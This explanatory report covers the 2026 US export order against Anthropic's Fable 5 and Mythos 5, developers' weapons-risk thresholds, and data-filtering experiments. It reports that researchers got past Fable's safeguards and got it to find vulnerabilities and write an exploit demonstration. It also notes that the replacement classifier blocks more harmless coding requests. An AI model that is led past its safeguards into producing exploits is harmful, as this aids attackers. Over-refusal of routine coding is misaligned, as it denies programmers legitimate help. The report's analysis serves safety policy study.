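On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

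At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or releasing it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the institute was evaluating the models at the time.

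Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). The second ground was the notice paragraph of the military-intelligence section. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

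The concern was cyber capability, not weapons engineering. The published accounts describe finding and exploiting software flaws, and none involves help with chemical, biological, nuclear or missile technology. The case therefore shows how broadly a government will interpret a catch-all clause to cover an AI model, but it is not evidence that general engineering skill transfers to controlled weapons fields.

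The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

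Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the finding is specific, down to the names of the models. If it is right, the behaviour in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. The finding doesn't settle whether the same technique could have unlocked something worse, though Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos. Officials may also have worried about reports that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though those reports rested on a single source and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

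More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end. On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed them in a second letter, writing that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. On the same day OpenAI limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had received no letter.

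Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that this was 18 days after Anthropic pulled it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards before release.

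### Whether the letter was lawful

Lawyers questioned almost every step between the two legal grounds and a worldwide ban. The most basic doubt is about which item was involved. The EAR control technology that is "required" for some other item, and Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick never identified that item. If it was the model itself, the department was treating a model as controlled technology for the first time.

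Another question is whether foreign use of Fable 5 involves an export at all. When a customer in Toronto uses the model, the weights stay on the company's servers and only text travels. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, technology does not count as released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the Bureau does not already have that power.

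The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, the line between using a model and obtaining it is less clear than the advisory opinions imply. Harvard Law Review questions this argument with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to the source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can copy a model's useful behaviour without recovering its weights.

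The military-intelligence ground also has problems. That section names particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer. The definition of a military-intelligence end use is also narrow. It covers work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of a military-intelligence organisation, and breaking into a computer network does not obviously fit. The government could instead rely on the wording about end users, which covers items for such an organisation without specifying the activity. That would help with China's military intelligence, but it would not explain why the order applied to a Canadian programmer.

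In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress also questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies. They asked whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether officials had tested all models against the same standard, and what would lead the department to rescind the requirement.

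Legion LegalTech, a Californian Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued on 23 June to have the order vacated, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no existing export classification covers access to models in the cloud. Legion also invoked a statutory protection for "informational materials", but that protection limits the president's sanctions powers, not the export statute. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the company filed.

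In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the order's legal framework "facially plausible", though he wrote before the text of the letter was public. He distinguished three things the government might be controlling. Weights fit the law best, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Particular dangerous answers might count as technology. Access to the running model is the hardest to justify controlling, and a ban on all foreign access would make sense only as a precaution against failing safeguards, when the dispute was over whether the safeguards were failing.

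That seems the right way to divide the question. The department had a reasonable case for stopping foreign employees from handling the weights, but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone the order affected.

Commerce also had a more conventional option. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could describe the models of concern in technical terms and put them in a holding category of the control list, where every developer could see the criteria. This would have taken longer and required officials to decide in public which capability they meant to control.

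### Added risk or any sensitive capability

The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argued that a larger policy choice underlies the legal one. Under what he calls the incremental-risk approach, a government controls a model when the model materially expands what an adversary could already do by other means. The capability-based approach controls a model because it has a sensitive capability, whether or not others offer it.

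Anthropic's defence was of the first kind. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, withdrawing Fable 5 denies an attacker very little, while American companies and their allies lose a valuable product. Controls on this basis would be rare. Like measurements of uplift, they compare a model with the alternatives.

Hoefer argues for capability-based control on the grounds that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and that a government which waits for proof of novelty may act too late. This argument is most persuasive for weights, because a downloaded copy can't be recalled. It is less persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. Even after a withdrawal, though, a foreign service would keep any vulnerabilities it had already found and any answers it had collected for distillation.

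Capability-based control is also easier to run. Officials need only test the model itself, whereas to measure added risk they must know what every other available model and tool can do, which changes from month to month. Hoefer expects agencies to favor the broader approach for this reason, whether or not it is better. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, can already assess capabilities, but he finds no published standard that connects its findings to particular restrictions.

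A made-up series of models shows how each approach can fail. Suppose that the best model on the market scores 30 out of 100 on some sensitive skill, and that each new release scores 4 points more than the last. A government that controls only models at least 10 points better than the best available will never act, even though the tenth release scores

30 + 10 × 4 = 70.

Each step was small, but the total change was large. A government that controls every model that scores 50 or more will act at the fifth release. From then on, it will also control every imitation that scores 50, including those that add nothing to what people can already download.

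The first failure occurs because the baseline moves with the market. If officials instead compared each model with the tools available at the start, they would notice a 12-point gain at the third release. But an old baseline becomes less realistic over time, because a real adversary can use today's tools too. A government that wants to control added risk must therefore decide how often to update the baseline, which Hoefer's account of the choice does not cover.

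Anthropic's proposed scale for bypasses partly answers the question of when to act. It would score how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. The scale starts with added risk, but the other criteria allow for cases in which a modest gain applies to many tasks or is easy to use. Because the scale is a draft by a company whose product had just been banned, others need to scrutinize it before a government relies on it.

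The evidence that became public would not have justified the order of 12 June under the added-risk approach. It might have under the capability-based approach, but that approach would also have justified similar orders against several other models, and the department sent none.

### From catch-alls to broader evaluations

One could argue from catch-all clauses that evaluators should look beyond the sensitive field and test general engineering. Export officials added these clauses to cover unlisted items because they found that lists miss things. An evaluator's bank of questions about weapons is also a kind of list, and experts can leave out the kinds of help that matter.

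The premise about lists is correct, and to that extent the history of export control is a reason not to rely only on a fixed set of weapons questions.

A catch-all clause covers almost every item but restricts few sales, because it applies only where there is a prohibited use or user. A furniture factory can still buy a capable machine. A test of an AI model's general engineering ability is just as broad, but its result doesn't depend on the use or user. The model's score is the same whether its next user is a student or a weapons designer, and more tests of the same kind would give a fuller picture of the model but no information about either person. An export rule that worked this way would require a licence for every capable machine, whoever the buyer was, which catch-alls let governments avoid.

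An AI company comes closest to a catch-all clause when it learns about its users by checking who holds an account, flagging worrying conversations, and keeping records that investigators can go back to. Anthropic kept customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to detect and study attacks. Catch-all clauses are a much better precedent for these measures than for a wider set of exam questions.

Catch-all clauses do give evaluations some support through official notice. An official who must decide whether a risk is unacceptable needs some idea of what the item could contribute, and control lists don't provide that for unlisted items. A good evaluation could, if it measured the uplift for a particular kind of user rather than just producing a high general score. Whether tests on civilian problems can measure that uplift is a separate question.

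A high score also does not give a developer "knowledge" in the legal sense. A company may know that its model could help a weapons engineer without knowing that any of its users is one. The position changes if a user reveals a prohibited purpose in the conversation, although it is unclear whether a company knows something that only its software has processed. The EAR definition of knowledge predates this question. But officials can infer knowledge from wilful avoidance, so a developer that deliberately kept no record of such conversations would be taking a legal risk, regardless of its model's score.

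## Where AI developers draw the edge of a weapons domain

Before a model can be scored on weapons-related ability, someone has to decide which abilities count. Developers mostly decide this themselves, in published safety frameworks that set out their capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026.

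The practice was rare two years earlier. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) surveyed what twelve developers had made public about biological risks by March 2024. They found specific thresholds only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind reported asking its model 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear information. Microsoft said it had thresholds for reviewing models before release but did not publish them.

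### Four kinds of boundary

To see the choices AI developers face, suppose a central bank worries about AI models helping forgers and has to decide which abilities to test.

A developer testing whether a model could help counterfeiters could draw the line by subject and test everything to do with banknotes and security printing. Test questions would be easy to write, and outsiders could see roughly what the test covers. But the test wouldn't distinguish a museum curator's question from a forger's, and it would miss a model that knows little about banknotes but is very good at repairing printing presses.

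The bank could instead describe a threat scenario, such as a gang with a small print shop, and test for help with whatever the gang would need. This would include press repair and perhaps bookkeeping. But real forgers may work differently, and nobody will test for help with a method the bank's experts never thought of.

A boundary based on severity would cover any help that could put more than €10 million of false notes into circulation in one operation. Its advantage is that it exempts no subject, but testers can't tell from it what to ask. It also leaves out small harms that add up. A thousand amateurs who each pass €20,000 in false notes do €20 million of damage, though each is far below the limit.

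Finally, the bank could ask how much the model helps a defined kind of user, for instance whether someone with no printing experience can now make a note that a shopkeeper accepts. Of the four, this comes closest to measuring uplift, and it counts help with general skills whenever those are what the amateur lacked. It leaves out the professional engraver, whom the model may help in different ways.

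Developers combine these approaches, and the combination determines whether general engineering falls inside the line.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Two of its four thresholds deal directly with weapons, and both cover only chemical and biological ones. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold for novel weapons concerns expertise that is hard to buy. The test is whether a model could replace a world-class specialist for a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team would otherwise have to recruit that specialist from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people.

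Each threshold combines a subject, a level of harm and a kind of user. The threshold for novel weapons also has a baseline that stays fixed as newer models are released, because "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Small changes in wording can substantially shift the edge of a weapons domain. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the danger from novel weapons as moderately resourced actors causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's version history. By July, the policy referred to a well-resourced team causing damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

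Anthropic's May 2025 policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, including one added that March for help to moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text. They speculate that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

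Anthropic covers other weapons only through a threshold for automated research. The threshold applies to models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. It currently tests models only on AI research because that work probably suits the strengths of current models, it is easier to assess than other fields, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

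The conditions for crossing this threshold are just as narrow. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings a 3-fold increase in computing power and a 3-fold gain in efficiency, the effective scale grows 9-fold, and a doubled year would bring

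9 × 9 = 81-fold growth.

A model that doubled the pace of weapons development would fit the general description of the threshold but would meet neither condition. This threshold is also much higher than the one for chemical and biological weapons, which a model meets if it significantly helps a person with a science degree.

### Whether AI research can stand in for other fields

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined this choice in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In February, Anthropic had called AI research its "early proxy" for automated research in general. It argued that because its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, the risk from automated research in any field was very low.

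That inference assumes that models will learn to automate AI research before weapons development, since otherwise the first would give no timely warning of the second. METR considers this order likely, but found no explicit argument for it in Anthropic's report and rated the omission a significant issue. The argument could draw on comparisons between models and human experts in several fields, randomised trials of uplift, or the impressions of specialists who have tried to automate their own work. Where models are still very weak, simple benchmark results might be enough.

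METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests and the lack of credible accounts of the model automating any dangerous field after months of public use. That evidence covers only one model, so it doesn't establish that later models will still be more capable at AI research than in other dangerous fields.

The assumption is plausible for fields that depend on slow physical experiments, but less obviously right for the parts of engineering that are done mostly on a computer, as AI research is.

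### OpenAI's categories and tiers

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy. A model that reaches a "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development as well. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

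OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a risk must meet before it gets its own thresholds. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met the criteria. Nuclear and radiological capabilities did not, and OpenAI made them a "research category", meaning that it is still working on threat models and tests for them.

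The newer governance framework has a category for all CBRN risks, divided into three tiers by the help a model gives. A Tier 1 model adds little to public information or gives experts minor help. Compared with the tools available in 2021, a Tier 2 model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A Tier 3 model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry a biological threat through the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

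Despite the heading, the tiers do not explicitly cover nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's early 2024 version was broader. Its highest threshold, as Pannu and colleagues quote it, covered a model that would let anyone create "a known CBRN threat" or that could complete the engineering cycle for one by itself. In the 2026 text, one of the corresponding phrases refers to biological or chemical threats and the other only to biological threats. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has narrowed its wording while its models have become much more capable.

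OpenAI concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" because of the resources involved and the legal controls. Building a working nuclear weapon requires knowledge that is extensive and classified, as well as nuclear material and specialised equipment. The company says it will keep researching threat models and consult national security bodies on how to assess them.

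### Legal definitions of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models both require developers to address very severe risks. OpenAI wrote one definition of these risks to satisfy both. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident.

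Because the figure of 50 applies to a single incident, one attack that killed 51 people would reach it, but forty attacks that killed five people each would not, even though they would kill 200 in all.

Anthropic uses the word "catastrophic" in two senses. In its policy, Anthropic uses it for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory meaning to separate compliance documents. But in a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk along the lines of SB 53. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under the law Anthropic proposed but fall far short of one under its own policy.

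A single conventional attack can kill more than 50 people, so conventional weapons would fall within OpenAI's legal definition if severity were the only test. In practice, OpenAI also limits the definition by subject. The categories it "currently addresses" are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which leaves out conventional weapons. The European code names the same four types of systemic risk, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

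### General ability as a trigger for testing

A developer could use scores on general tests to decide which models need a closer look, as the Frontier Model Forum's method of comparing benchmarks suggests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes such a score the formal trigger in its framework, but both use rougher signs of general ability.

Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It does not define the phrase numerically, but an earlier version of its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with efficiency gains, or after six months of other improvements.

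OpenAI's governance framework applies to models covered by the Californian and European rules, which depend partly on how much computation went into training. Anthropic proposed a similar rule for federal law. It would apply to developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Training computation is a rough measure of ability, and Anthropic acknowledges that the amount needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

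Once a model is in scope, developers test it on specific subjects. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations that approximate each risk. Some of these can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the company also considers red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and more expensive outside evaluations. In 2024, according to Pannu and colleagues, Anthropic required a discussion with experts if a model improved by 25% over the older Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of biology questions.

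A model's general ability therefore affects whether a developer tests it, but the developer's list of subjects determines what the tests cover. A model that is far better at mechanical engineering than its predecessor will probably get a new round of tests, but these will cover biology, chemistry, cyber skills and AI research.

### Where conventional weapons and engineering end up

| Framework | Nuclear weapons | Conventional weapons | General engineering |
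|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | No threshold of their own | "Weapons development" is an example under automated research, but untested | Robotics and energy are examples under automated research, but untested |
| OpenAI, preparedness update of April 2025 | Research category | Not listed | Not listed |
| OpenAI, governance framework of May 2026 | In the CBRN category, without explicit mention in the tiers | Not listed | Counts only as part of help with a listed threat |
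| European code | In the CBRN category | Not among the four types | Not among the four types |

A company's rules on misuse can cover weapons that its thresholds do not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development as one of seven areas in which its investigators disrupted activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Investigators look at what particular users have tried to do, usually after the model is on sale, whereas developers test against a threshold beforehand. Anthropic investigates misuse involving conventional weapons but has no test for them that could delay a model's release.

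The same investigation shows that a boundary designed around novices can let expert work through. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude in projects to redesign toxins. Much of the work had a medical purpose, and some of it concerned compounds derived from toxins on the Australia Group's control list. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work pass. Anthropic says this was "by design", because it built the classifier to keep novices from developing known weapons, and these were trained scientists studying new compounds. It banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

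An export official working from the control list would have drawn the line elsewhere, though not necessarily better. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A classifier strict enough to stop every dual-use project would also have stopped much legitimate work. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify an expert's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Under such programmes, the boundary depends partly on who makes a request rather than only on its content.

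### The developers' reasons for narrow scope

The simplest reason to prioritize a risk is its severity. OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of its other CBRN work because biological threats could do the most harm. Anthropic selects risks by combining the likely damage with its probability, and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether AI has a clear role in creating the risk, beyond that of other technologies, and whether there would be early warning of the threat.

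The argument for how nuclear weapons are treated rests on physical barriers rather than severity, since they are at least as destructive as most chemical weapons. It is a good argument about individuals and small groups, who could have perfect instructions and still be unable to get the material. It is weaker for a government that already has a programme, which may have the material and equipment but too few skilled engineers. The 2025 threshold for state programmes covered such governments, but Anthropic's rewrite removed it.

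Secrecy is an awkward reason for leaving a field out, because outsiders who can't fully study how a model might contribute to a nuclear weapon also can't show that the contribution is small. OpenAI's plan to work with national security bodies is the sensible response, but until those bodies publish something, the public has little basis for judging the risk.

Measurability is the most debatable of the five criteria on OpenAI's list. It has a practical purpose, because a threshold that nobody can test will either never trigger or trigger at random. But it also makes the policy's scope depend on which tests already exist. A field without good tests stays a research category and therefore doesn't hold up a release.

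Even the fields that developers chose because they were easy to measure have become hard to measure. By February, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning its models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. According to METR, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out automated AI research. The lowest probability they could choose on the key question was "<50%", which could mean almost no risk or a risk of nearly one in two. In August, Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had given ease of testing as one reason for testing AI research alone, and that reason is now weaker.

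A last reason is limited attention. Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks produces stronger safeguards and analyses than spreading effort thinly across many, and that some of the results carry over to other risks. The second claim is empirical, and it has the same gap that METR found in the argument about AI research.

### Concentrating on the worst outcomes

Pannu and colleagues make the fullest case for a narrow scope, in biology. They observe that nearly all biological research poses little risk to society, while a few kinds could contribute to a pandemic. There may be little chance to stop a pandemic once it begins, so prevention matters more than it does for harms that people can contain afterwards. Testing models for every possible biological accident or misdeed would be infeasible, and would sacrifice too much scientific knowledge and preparedness for natural outbreaks.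 They conclude that evaluators should concentrate first on abilities that could lead to pandemic-scale harm, test for them before release, and agree in advance how to respond to each result.

Their advice covers a narrow range of severity but a fairly broad range of methods. They recommend that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities and judge each by what it could do in combination with others. They reject lists of specific pathogens as the basis for tests because lists become outdated and give false reassurance, though they still consider lists useful for export controls on whole organisms. They also advise against building tests around specific threat scenarios, arguing that nobody can predict how a future attacker will misuse biology.

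That last point brings general skills back into scope. They list help with troubleshooting, planning experiments and running laboratory robots among the developments that might lower the barriers that have held back dangerous biological work. None of these is specific to weapons, or even to biology. An evaluator who works backwards from the worst outcome will eventually arrive at ordinary technical competence.

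It is uncertain how much of the argument applies to engineering. The point about feasibility is stronger there, because engineering is an even wider field than biology. The point about pandemics does not apply, since machines and explosives don't spread from person to person. Both considerations favour leaving conventional weapons out of the most demanding tests. They conflict for nuclear weapons, because the possible harm is enormous even without contagion.

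The main objection to a narrow scope is that developers may not discover that they have left out a dangerous field. If a developer tests only four fields, the absence of alarming results in a fifth is not evidence that the model is safe there. Investigations of misuse provide a partial check, but they find only misuse that users attempt on the company's own service and that its staff notice. They also come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

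When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it removed the references to cyber operations, which it had only ever classed as a capability under "active assessment". Four months later, the Commerce Department gave cyber capability as its reason for cutting off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd that the company's August report still left cyber out of its core threats. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with the risk.

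Anthropic was using safeguards and restricted access to manage the model's cyber abilities, but the policy set no threshold for them. As a result, when officials and the company disagreed about how serious the bypass was, nobody could check the model against a level of cyber ability set in advance.

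## What happens when a subject is removed from training

A developer's list of weapons subjects works as a boundary only if a model's ability in those subjects comes mainly from texts about them. If the ability comes largely from related science, a model could do well on a listed subject without training on any text about it. Researchers can check this by training two models in the same way, except that they leave the subject out of one model's training text, and then testing both on it. If related science accounts for most of the ability, the model trained without the subject should do nearly as well as the other. Otherwise, it should do little better than chance.

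Removing a subject from training gives stronger evidence than a correlation between test scores, because the researchers change the training themselves. But filtering mistakes can distort the result in either direction. If a filter misses some texts on the subject, the model can learn from them directly, and the result looks like transfer. If the filter also discards texts on related subjects, it removes knowledge that might have helped, so transfer looks weaker than it is. Most researchers ran these experiments to learn whether filtering makes models safer, so their evidence about transfer is a by-product.

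### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training text and tried to keep biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

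One study compared two ways of filtering medical text out of training data. A document filter drops a whole page if a classifier labels it medical. A token filter cuts only the medical tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). If a page on farming mentions a vaccine, the token filter would cut the medical phrase and keep the rest.

To measure the damage, Rathi and Radford used loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. They then converted the loss on medical articles into a "compute slowdown":

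compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

After token filtering, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

That does not make the model 7,000 times worse at medicine, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10%. A factor of 7,000 is about 3.85 tenfold steps, and

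0.9^3.85 ≈ 0.67,

so the filtered model's loss would be about 50% higher than that of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. A slowdown of 30 would mean a loss about 17% higher.

The exact figure of 7,000 is also somewhat uncertain, because it probably relies on extending the curve below the smallest model tested. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the largest model used roughly (1,800 ÷ 61)² ≈ 870 times the compute of the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would therefore be smaller than any in the series. The large gap between the two filters is more reliable.

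Results on other tests were consistent with the loss figures. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On health questions that members of the public commonly ask, another AI model judged the token-filtered models' answers to be at least ten times less correct. Biology scores fell slightly after token filtering, while scores in other sciences and in the humanities did not change.

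So in these models, knowledge of biology helped very little with medicine. But the token filter had also removed medical phrases from biology texts, and some of those phrases may have been what lets knowledge of one subject help with the other.

The difference between 30 and 7,000 also shows how much medical content non-medical documents contain. A researcher who had run only the document filter might have attributed the remaining ability to biology, when much of it came from stray medical sentences. Rathi and Radford recall a similar, older case in which the language model GPT-2 learned basic French from the small amount of French quoted in its English training documents.

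Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels and found that even a slight increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

### Removing the neighbours as well

If text on related subjects contains some of a removed subject's content, removing that text too should further lower the model's ability in the removed subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters using a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. One filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, which were 3.7% of the text. The stricter filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

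The stricter filter removed more of the model's biology knowledge, so the neighbouring articles had been supplying some of it. This may be transfer, where understanding chemistry helps a model with biology, or the articles may have contained biology themselves. Each article had a single label, so a page about a disease could count as medicine even if half of it explained how a healthy organ works.

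A third model in the study helps to separate these explanations. Instead of discarding biology, Shilov and colleagues confined it to a small reserved part of the network:

1. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved part could change.
2. When it trained on articles that were clearly about something else, the reserved part was switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
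3. Most of the non-biology articles went through ordinary training, in which every part could change.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

This method, called knowledge localisation, can catch biology that was not labelled as such, because a biology passage in a medical article tends to change the part of the network that already handles biology.

The resulting model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model. Yet it predicted text on the neighbouring subjects better than the strictly filtered model did, though worse than the model that had lost only biology articles. If the neighbouring subjects had helped with biology mainly through a shared understanding inseparable from chemistry or medicine, removing that much biology should have harmed predictions on those subjects more. Much of what they contributed was probably biology content labelled as other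 subjects.

Some knowledge seemed to transfer between subjects. Removing only the biology articles made the model worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment, as expected. But these results come from one small model and measure only loss.

### How much carries over depends on the subject

Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, which may be why so little of it survived filtering. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) first tested material with little specialized vocabulary, two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Models trained without stories about a deadline or time limit reached the same loss on those stories as an unfiltered model 65% of the way through its training.

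The reciprocal of that figure gives a slowdown of 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5, compared with 7,000 for medicine. The two measures differ somewhat, since Roland and colleagues follow one model through its training while Rathi and Radford compare models of different sizes, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A story about a deadline uses much the same words and plots as any other story, so a model can learn most of what it needs elsewhere.

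Roland and colleagues then trained models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. They gave each subject its own small module, which they could switch off after training. Models with the modules off behaved much like models that had never been trained on the subjects. The researchers think that training on all four subjects together also improved performance on the ones they kept, through transfer between them, but they did not test this separately.

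Nuclear physics is the subject in these experiments closest to weapons-related engineering. The main results average the removed subjects together, so they don't show whether models learn more about nuclear physics than about Lisp from general scientific text.

When half of the training text had no subject labels, ordinary filtering left the models, on average, as good at the supposedly removed subjects as an unfiltered model had been 85% of the way through its training. Anyone who didn't know about the missing labels could have mistaken this for very strong transfer from the remaining subjects.

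In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap in loss between filtered and unfiltered versions widened with size. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other texts. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement depends on the subject itself. This explanation of the gap is plausible, but loss measures how well a model predicts text, and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems may not follow the same pattern.

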